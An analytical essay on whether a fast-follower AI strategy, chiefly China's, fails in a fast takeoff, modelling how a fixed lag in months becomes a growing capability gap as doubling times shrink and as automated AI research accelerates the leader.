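# When a fast-follower strategy in AI fails: conditions under a fast takeoff

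## What does a fast follower in AI bet on?

A fast follower is a company or country that lets a rival develop a new technology first, then copies it quickly and for less money. In artificial intelligence (AI), the follower aims to match the leader, which is the developer or country with the most capable systems. The frontier is the highest capability anyone has reached by a given date. The follower's lag is the time between the leader reaching some level of capability and the follower reaching it.

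China is the main example of a fast follower in AI. Its best-known developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have for several years produced models close behind those of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But most of the world follows in some way. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses the term "secondary actors" for organisations that spend seriously on AI without trying to advance the frontier, such as large companies that build AI into their products. Smaller countries often follow by using other followers' models. Developers from Japan to Africa build on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, as Kyle Chan of Brookings reports in *China is running multiple AI races*, and the American company Airbnb relies heavily on an Alibaba model for customer service.

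### Why following is cheap

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Compute is the computing power available for training models, running them and experimenting with new ones. A leader has to spend some of its compute on ideas that fail. A follower knows from the start that the model can be built, and often roughly how, because much of the method is public. For example, Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in a 2017 paper.

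Some developers publish their models' parameters, or "weights", the numbers that largely make up a trained model. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most leading American ones are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's service.

Developers can still learn from a strong closed model through distillation, which means collecting its outputs and training a cheaper model on them. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how those companies build, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the charge as an attack on the country's AI development. Chan thinks distillation explains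 only part of the Chinese results, since it has limits and Chinese companies publish reports of real innovations. An analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites one of these innovations, more efficient ways to calculate which parts of a text bear on each other, which cut the complexity of that step about tenfold. Both explanations can be true, and how much each contributes matters to a follower, because a leader can try to withhold its models' outputs but has much less control over a rival's own engineering.

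Training costs also fall as people find better training methods, because a given level of capability then takes less compute to reach, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. Published estimates of this reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the smallest amount of training compute that any model has so far needed to reach each level of capability. On that measure, the compute needed halves every two months. The measure includes anything that lets a later model reach the same level with less training, so some of the reduction may come from learning from stronger models.

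A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and full access to every improvement in method can repeat the leader's training run after about two years if compute requirements fall threefold a year. If they fall sixtyfold a year, it can do so in less than seven months.

None of this brings the follower level with the leader. Pilz and colleagues model a developer's performance as a function of its investment in training compute. As chips and methods improve, a given level of performance takes less investment (the access effect), and a given investment yields higher performance (the performance effect). The access effect lets followers in, but the leader benefits from the performance effect too, so by the time the follower reaches the old frontier, the leader has usually moved on. Prices show the same pattern. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price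 of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, while the price of running frontier models rises by a factor of 3 to 18.

Tasks with a performance ceiling are an exception, because a follower can catch up completely. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model gains almost nothing. Many commercial tasks may have a similar practical ceiling. The cofounder of Larridin, a company that measures AI use in businesses, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle around 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the American cost. American models keep their advantage on the most complex work.

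### The Chinese plan

The blogger Scott Alexander describes China's strategy in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025). He divides the race into compute, models and applications. America then had about ten times China's compute, which he equates to a lead of one or two years in models. He thinks China is most likely to win in applications, especially in manufacturing and infrastructure.

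According to Alexander, China plans to spend about ten years catching up in chip production. Until then, it accepts weaker models but tries to keep them only one or two years behind America's, rather than four or five, by smuggling chips and taking American advances. It also deploys its models as widely as possible. American AI might be a generation ahead and still do little except answer questions from a data centre, while China's older models run robots, drones and missile targeting.

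Alexander says this account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is a reconstruction, not a published Chinese plan, but public documents are consistent with it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost all mental work. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

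If AI is like electricity, a lag of months matters little. The gains from electricity came over decades, as factories, homes and railways reorganised around it, so a country that began with slightly older generators could still do well. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes this as a different theory of how a country wins leadership in AI, through wide adoption and constant refinement rather than a single breakthrough model. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this route or has no other. Necessity seems to play a large part, given the gap in spending. The four biggest American spenders put at least $350 billion into capital investment in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud companies, though another estimate for China went as high as $98 billion.

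The plan looks much worse if AI is unlike electricity. Alexander argues that Chinese leaders could not be so relaxed about a lag of one or two years if they expected superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field. The speed of its arrival also matters. In a fast takeoff, years of AI progress at the earlier pace happen within about a year or less, so a one-year lag could span most of the change. In a slow takeoff, AI may end up just as capable, but it takes many years, so a one-year lag is only a nuisance and rivals have time to respond.

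Calling Chinese AI firms "followers" is a simplification. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they are pursuing AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* records that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claims it is on par with leading Western models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Ideas also spread from Chinese firms to Western ones. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising the large-scale use of the "mixture of experts" design in open models, though DeepSeek did not invent it. The design saves compute by activating only part of a model at a time, and leading developers everywhere now use it. Some Chinese firms would evidently lead if they could afford to. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

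### Three assumptions

The strategy makes sense only if its users are right about three things.

1. **Advances keep spreading.** The leader's discoveries have to reach the follower through papers, open-weight models, departing staff, distillation or theft.
2. **A lag in months stays tolerable.** Whatever the leader can do in the meantime must not settle the contest.
3. **The inputs for catching up stay obtainable.** The follower needs enough chips, electricity, money and skilled people to turn a copied idea into a working model.

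There is already dispute about whether advances spread as freely as followers hope. Alexander thinks that most of them quickly reach the other country, by diffusion or theft. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It finds that improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period it covers, but that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The 61-fold gap is an extreme, but the result suggests that a good part of what the best developers know stays with them.

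Followers can point to a good record of keeping the lag short. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts Chinese models two to three months behind American ones, down from 12–14 months, although other measurements differ. A lag of a few months is reassuring only as long as AI advances by about the same amount each month.

Chips are the hardest input to get. Alexander does not expect China to compete seriously on compute until about 2035, and says its developers have trained mainly on American chips that they stockpiled before export controls or have smuggled in since. According to Luong's figures for the largest models of 2025, the American company xAI used about 33 times as much training compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Max. Falling costs have made up for much of the shortage. Being short of chips also makes a follower more dependent on the spread of other people's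 ideas and methods.

### Where the bet pays

How much these assumptions matter depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay addressed to Washington, describes eight possible worlds. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser until January 2025. The worlds come from combining two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier or counting on imitation.

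For a follower, the question about racing is a decision of its own. The four worlds in which China chooses not to race therefore show what following might bring:

| | Catching up is easy | Catching up is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **AI levels off** | The leader invents, others copy, and the contest is over whose systems spread most widely | The leader keeps a comfortable lead, and the follower concentrates on applications |
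| **AI reaches superintelligence** | The leader is alone at the top for a short time, then others arrive | The leader stands alone and can shape the order that follows |

If AI levels off, following is a reasonable choice even when copying is hard, because the follower loses market share and influence but keeps its independence. If superintelligence is possible, the choice depends on how easy it is to catch up. Even if catching up is easy, Sullivan and Feldman warn that letting others reach superintelligence first leaves the follower vulnerable, however briefly.

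They also mention a more extreme possibility, that once AI systems can improve themselves, the lead compounds and catching up becomes effectively impossible. They treat this as the limiting case of "hard to catch up" and do not assume it. That is sensible for a planner who has to cover eight worlds, but it treats the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of catching the leader as separate questions. A fast takeoff may link them, because AI systems that do the research that produces better AI would both speed up progress and make the leader harder to catch.

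### What counts as failure

A fast-follower strategy fails when three conditions hold together: the capability gap grows, the follower has no way to close it in time, and the leader can use its advantage before the follower catches up. A bad year for the follower doesn't by itself mean the strategy has failed.

The capability gap is the difference in capability between leader and follower on the same day. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how countries might agree to restrain AI, distinguishes it from the lag and from catch-up time, the number of months for which the leader could stop work and still be ahead. The gap can grow while the follower stays exactly six months behind, if the leader advances more in six months than it used to. A growing gap is not enough to make the strategy fail. Pilz and colleagues observe that leaders have for years raised their spending on compute faster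 than everyone else, which widens the gap, yet older capabilities have kept spreading.

A follower can abandon its strategy and start racing. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would do this "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. If a crash programme of building, buying, copying and stealing could still close the gap, the follower has lost time and money but can recover. It has to catch up before the leader can use its advantage to do something the follower cannot later undo.

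A leader's advantage might be military or economic. In Washington, the idea that whoever reaches advanced AI first gains lasting dominance is called "decisive strategic advantage". A leader may also have a large advantage and gain little from it, as in Alexander's picture of a brilliant model that sits in a data centre answering questions. Asia Society's paper cites the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years, as a sign that rivals will replicate advanced AI as well. That is a fair precedent for how fast a determined state can copy a technology. But a capable enough AI system can help build the next one, which a bomb can't, so a four-year lag in AI could leave a follower much further back than the same lag did in nuclear weapons.

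## What does a lag of a few months cost as progress speeds up?

How much a lag hurts the follower depends on how much the leader gains in that time. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader has doubled its capability L/D times since it was where the follower is now, so it is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage at a 3-month lag | At a 7-month lag | At a 12-month lag |
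|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.85 | 10 |
| 1 month | 8 | 128 | 4,096 |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. That lag is a modest handicap if capability doubles once a year, but if capability doubles every month, the same lag leaves the follower more than a hundredfold behind. In November 2026, time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

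To hold the leader's advantage at a factor of 2, the lag has to equal the doubling time, D. To hold it at any other factor R, the lag has to equal D × log₂(R), which also shrinks in proportion to D. So if a follower was a year behind when capability doubled yearly, it has to get within 3.6 months of the leader to keep its relative position once capability doubles every 3.6 months.

The factor applies only to the quantity that is doubling. A model with four times the time horizon may be worth far more than four times as much to a developer that wants to automate its research, and no more to a shop that only needs its emails answered. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score, measures progress in points rather than ratios, so the gap is the leader's yearly gain multiplied by the lag in years. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*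 (scaling01, July 2026) put OpenAI's pace at 14.3 points a year and Anthropic's at 25. (Anthropic's figure includes an estimated score for Mythos Preview, a model then open only to selected organisations.) A seven-month lag is therefore about 8 points at OpenAI's pace and almost 15 at Anthropic's.

### When the doubling time keeps falling

If AI helps build better AI, each doubling may come sooner than the one before. In the simplest curve with this property, capability is proportional to 1/(T−t), where t is the current date and T is a fixed date in the future. Two years before T, capability takes 12 months to double. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that three.

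A follower L months behind has the capability the leader had L months ago, which is proportional to 1/(T−t+L). The leader's capability is therefore 1 + L/(T−t) times the follower's. This ratio rises without limit as t approaches T, even though L stays the same.

| Months left before T | Leader's advantage at a constant 7-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.3 | 7 months |
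| 12 | 1.6 | 3.5 months |
| 7 | 2 | 2 months |
| 3 | 3.3 | 26 days |
| 1 | 8 | 9 days |

The leader's advantage can grow even as the follower's lag in months shrinks. If the lag falls from seven months to four while the time left before T falls from 24 months to three, the advantage grows from a factor of 1.3 to 2.3, because the doubling time has fallen by seven-eighths and the lag by less than half.

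No real quantity grows to infinity, so T is only the date by which the formula must have stopped being true. A shortage of chips or the limits of software could slow progress well before then, and the ratio might level off at 3 or at 300.

The same effect appears on curves that end at a finite level. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan models a takeoff that starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over 18 months, taking about 15 months to reach 0.5 and about three more to reach 1. By the model's equations, a follower that stayed exactly six months behind would start 0.06 below the leader and be about 0.71 below when the leader reached 1. Li Gan chose the model's numbers to illustrate a scenario, not as a forecast.

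When progress accelerates, it also matters which lag people quote. scaling01 separates the backward-looking lag (how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability) from the forward-looking lag (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability). The two are equal only if the lag is constant. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Extending the trends of Moonshot and Zhipu (Z AI) gave a forward-looking lag of nearly nine months behind Mythos Preview. The forward-looking figure is much less certain because it is a forecast, but it is the one a follower needs, since the backward-looking lag measures time that has already passed.

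### How long imitation takes

A follower spends its lag noticing an advance, reproducing it, training a model that uses it and deploying that model. Whether it can shorten the lag as fast as the doubling time falls depends on these steps.

Evidence from older industries is mildly encouraging for followers. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield reports on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Imitators needed on average about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of the cost. If the time ratio held in AI, imitation would speed up along with invention and the capability gap would stay constant. But the ratio varied widely between products. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing,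 often because the innovator had know-how from related products that no patent disclosed.

**Noticing.** In a survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals usually learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and how it worked in detail within about a year. AI developers announce most of their models, so rivals hear of them at once. But the lag starts when the leader begins to benefit from a model, which may be before the announcement. As scaling01 points out, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, six weeks amounts to a factor of 1.3. AI can help a follower read every paper and test every new product, but it can't reveal a model that the leader keeps to itself.

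A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release despite limited public information, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Reproducing a result is the step that AI could shorten most, since much of it consists of writing and debugging code. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex four papers without their authors' code, and Codex completed all twelve attempts, with elapsed times measured in hours.

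Results on a wider range of papers are less impressive. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the best agent tested reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained weights. Without code, its success rate was 12%. That agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures probably understate what a follower could now do. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) identifies a more lasting difficulty. Developers train agents mostly on well-specified problems, but replication requires working out details that a paper omits. A follower would have to work out far more if the leader published nothing.

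**Training.** Even a company that immediately knew how to copy a closed model would have to start a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. The 3-month column of the first table is therefore a rough minimum for the gap if the follower learns of an advance on release day and trains from scratch. The gap can be shorter if the follower adds a new technique to a model it already has or steals the finished weights.

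Faster progress also shortens the leader's training runs, because a run that goes on too long produces a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimated that at 2025 rates of progress, the longest worthwhile run was about 8.6 months, which is 1.44 times the doubling time of the combined efficiency of chips and methods. If that efficiency doubled every month, the longest worthwhile run would be about six weeks. A follower's runs could shrink in the same way if it had the improved methods and enough chips.

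**Deploying.** The follower then has to test the model, run it for large numbers of users and fit it into their work. AI can speed up the software side of this. But the number of chips limits how many copies the follower can run and how fast they work, and factories and armies take time to re-equip. A follower can save some time by testing less. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing may add about a month to American release dates, which would make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

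Part of the lag shrinks as progress speeds up, and part doesn't. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when capability doubles every seven months, which puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2. Three of those months never shrink, and the other four shrink in proportion to the doubling time. When capability doubles every 3.6 months, the lag falls to 5.1 months, but the leader's advantage grows to a factor of 2.6. When it doubles every month, the lag falls to 3.6 months and the factor rises to 12. The three fixed months cause all of this growth, because without them the factor would stay at 1.5 whatever the doubling time.

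A follower takes longer to catch up completely than its lag suggests, even if the leader stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and has to make the remaining progress through its own slower research.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecasting scenario, argued that a single company or country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take over the world, even in a gradual takeoff. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from January 2021, gives an improved version of the argument, then explains what was wrong with it.

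Kokotajlo imagined a gradual takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. A 30-year lead in technology was plausibly enough to dominate everyone else during and after the Industrial Revolution, though probably not for much of history before it. This suggested to him that the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, so 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a gradual AI takeoff. Technological leads of that length are fairly common, and a leader that held one for a few years might gain a decisive advantage. He thought nobody had done so during the Industrial Revolution because spies and copiers had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. An AI company could keep its ideas inside one organisation, and would need to do so for only a few years or months.

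Kokotajlo's mistake was to treat a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. Suppose a company has secret ideas that would take its rivals three years to match at the old pace. Once everyone innovates ten times faster, the rivals can match them in under four months. Kokotajlo estimates that the company would need a three-year lead to dominate at the faster pace, so it has a tenth of the lead it needs, the same fraction as before the speedup.

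Kokotajlo compares the contest to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. This represents the case where every developer keeps all its ideas secret, and it matches the constant lag and growing gap worked out above. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own and the rest are public, it is as if a strong wind supplied 90% of the lead car's acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The distance between them then grows slightly, while the time between them shrinks dramatically. Holding a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

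He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a takeoff spread across many developers tends to prevent any of them from gaining a decisive advantage. But he still believed that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. He also thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to gain a decisive advantage. When a commenter suggested that such an advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than clock time, he agreed that this could be a better model. If so, a shorter lag helps a follower only if the lead in ideas shrinks too.

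The harm that faster progress does to a follower depends largely on how much of the leader's progress comes from public ideas. If 90% does, the harm is small. If almost none does, a follower can copy the leader's whole path at a constant delay and still end up too far behind to catch up.

### What the leader can do before the follower arrives

In a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

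Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness (2024) that a short lead in AI could be decisive militarily. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would make a lead of one to three years just as decisive. He thinks a lead of months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. This assumes that inventions become working weapons almost as fast as AI can think of them, or that hacking and small drone swarms are enough. A follower with nuclear weapons could also threaten retaliation. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could overcome this threat, for example by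 finding submarines that are now undetectable, but that is the most speculative part of his case.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a leader might gain dominance without attacking anyone. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. But once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work, a country can invest its output in making more of them, which then produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Davidson uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. This is the same type of curve as the one that grows without limit as time approaches T. If two countries differ only in starting size, the smaller reaches each level of output a fixed time after the larger, yet the larger eventually produces almost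 all of their combined output.

That conclusion assumes that growth accelerates until output doubles every couple of years or faster, and most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much. It also assumes that the leading country or bloc starts with more than half of world output, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. America produces about 25%, so the countries producing the other 75% could outgrow it. Davidson thinks America could plausibly reach more than half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and notes that America and its allies together already produce that much. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be costly, but a leader could separate from the others gradually.

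The main objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than America for decades because adopting an existing technology is easier than inventing one. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, with a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power to think, made similar systems much easier to build. Preventing this copying would be hard and would go against the interests of the leader's own companies. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside America, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, and the new robots would largely come from foreign plants. Davidson finds this objection fairly convincing. He concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to block the spread of technology, most likely by America and its allies against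 authoritarian countries.

That conclusion is less reassuring for China than for a country like Germany, since American export controls on AI chips already target China. Diffusion also protects a follower only if copying speeds up along with invention. Engineers may need months to take apart and copy an imported robot, however quickly AI designed it. Their own AI could help, but it would be older than the leader's, and the leader might have replaced the design before they finished.

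Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that a single company could amass more physical capital than the rest of the world combined. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would then have to build up the capital before a rival arrived. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of machines and has nine months left. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's machines would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson originally guessed that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI could match people at all work. He later raised his estimate of the company's odds, because it would have much stronger AI by the end of a software-driven burst of progress.

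If the company's $1 trillion doubled every year, it would grow to only $1.5 trillion in a seven-month window. At that rate, a country that began with 25% of world output would reach about 33% in the same window if no other country grew. To reach half, it would have to double its output about every 4.4 months. So a follower seven months behind may lose a contest decided by software or surprise, but may not lose one decided by factories unless factories can multiply far faster than they ever have.

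An economic lead might not last either, because the leader's growth would slow once it reached the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by using its lead to claim resources that nobody yet owns, above all solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of those resources.

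## How could automated AI research widen a leader's gap?

Until recently, people did almost all AI research, so a leader could speed up mainly by hiring more of them or buying more chips. A leader whose models can do research has another option, which a follower with weaker models gets only later. It works as a loop, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

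1. The leader trains a model that can do much of an AI researcher's work, such as designing experiments, writing code and analysing results.
2. It runs many copies of the model at once. Training takes far more compute than running one copy, so a company that could train a frontier model in 2025 could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips.
3. The copies look for better software, which here includes model designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model.
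4. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or copies that think faster or better. The company then gets more research done each month, which leads to still better software.

People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for AI that designs and develops its own successor without people, which the company says has not happened yet. A follower mainly needs to know whether the loop gives the leader a limited boost or makes each improvement come sooner than the last.

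### What makes progress accelerate

Each round of the loop adds research effort, but it also uses up the easiest improvements. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two months its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows.

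If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and the next doubling takes just over a month. Progress keeps speeding up, and the toy model reaches infinity after eight months. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, the pace would stay constant, and if it took more, progress would slow down.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency (S) doubles when cumulative research effort (Q) doubles, so S is proportional to Q^r. If research is fully automated and the stock of chips is fixed, the research done each month is proportional to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(1−1/r), so growth speeds up as S rises if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

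Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. They think the best AI systems were already improving at roughly this rate, with growing numbers of chips. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, less than 8 and less than 5 days.

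### How large r might be

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency in a field with the growth of research on it. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI work that Eth and Davidson cite. The estimate for language models is by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and comes from a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| Field | Central estimate of r |
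|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a common type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson rely most on image recognition, which has the best data, but even there the estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. That range covers only reductions in the computing power needed for training, so they raise it to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because researchers in all these fields had more computing power every year and could run more experiments.

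Davidson and Thomas Houlden set out these adjustments in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from 1.4 and double it, because more efficient training also produces smarter models. They then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments has stopped growing, and to 1.7 because some past algorithms became possible only with larger computers. They subtract another 0.5 for the easy improvements people will have used up by 2030, which leaves a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

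The result is close to the measured 1.4 only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Dropping only the first adjustment would put the result well below 1.

Tadepalli uses a different method and also gets a result near the threshold. He estimates that the efficiency of AI on a fixed set of tasks has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Of the inputs, published estimates differ most on how fast efficiency is improving, and better data on this would do more than anything else to settle the question.

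### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute constant and assume that software progress initially becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They then calculate how much AI progress the company could make in a short period, measured in years of progress at recent rates, which include gains from both better software and more compute.

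| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting into a year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

If three years of progress were spread evenly over one year, a follower seven months behind would be the equivalent of 21 months behind at the old pace. With ten years of progress in one year, it would be the equivalent of almost six years behind.

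How long such a burst could last depends on how much room software has to improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient, or between a million and ten million billion times. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap between AI and human learning at two to six orders of magnitude. They add four to ten more because software can avoid many of the brain's limits, such as slow signals, a short life and having to communicate in language.

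The authors acknowledge that most of that range is guesswork. The largest improvement they found on record was about two orders of magnitude, for training a model equivalent to GPT-2. They advise readers to take at most one significant figure of their results seriously. More broadly, they conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a radically new approach to AI.

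### A leader and a follower on the same curve

Suppose two companies have equal compute and neither benefits from the other's research. The leader automates its research at month 0 and the follower at month 7. For each, the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, and later doublings follow the formula S^(1−1/r). The table shows the leader's gap, measured in doublings.

| r | Gap at month 7 | Gap at month 10 | Gap at month 24 |
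|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 9.8 | – |

The gap is the number of doublings the leader has made during the lag, so it grows if the leader is speeding up and shrinks if the leader is slowing down.

At month 10, a gap of 1.6 doublings puts the leader ahead by a factor of 3. A gap of 9.8 doublings puts it ahead by a factor of almost 900. The last row has no figure for month 24 because the formula reaches infinity after 10.2 months. With an r of 1.2, it reaches infinity after 27.5 months. The gap then grows so slowly at first that a follower could easily mistake it for a stable one.

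A large initial speed-up from automation can also put a leader far ahead for a few months, even without lasting acceleration. Davidson and Houlden think software has recently been doubling about every three months, in a unit that counts smarter models as well as cheaper ones. Their median estimate of an eightfold initial speed-up would shorten the first doubling to about 11 days. If r is 0.7, the leader would then be 6.8 doublings ahead at month 7, a factor of more than 100, although its progress had been slowing from the start. By month 10, the follower would have gone through most of the same burst, and the gap would have shrunk to 3.4 doublings.

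The simple formula also exaggerates how sharply progress accelerates, because it assumes that doubling monthly research effort doubles progress. In practice, researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and compete for chips. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only 23%, so the growth rate of S varies as S^(0.3 × (1−1/r)). The gap still grows only if r is above 1, but it grows much more slowly. With an r of 2 and a first doubling of three months, it rises from 2.5 doublings at month 7 to 2.8 at month 10, compared with 3.3 to 9.8 under the simple formula.

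### A ceiling on efficiency

Software efficiency has a limit, so r must eventually fall. Davidson and Houlden model this by lowering r by the same amount each time efficiency doubles, until it reaches zero at the limit.

Under their rule, the follower recovers as the leader nears the limit of software improvement. Suppose r starts at 2, the first doubling takes three months, and software efficiency can double only 20 times, or about a million-fold. Without the allowance for duplicated work, the gap between the two companies peaks in the fourteenth month at about 13 doublings, a factor of more than 8,000. The leader is then close to the limit and hardly improving, while the follower is in its fastest period of improvement. The gap falls to about 7 doublings by month 18 and to less than 1 by month 24.

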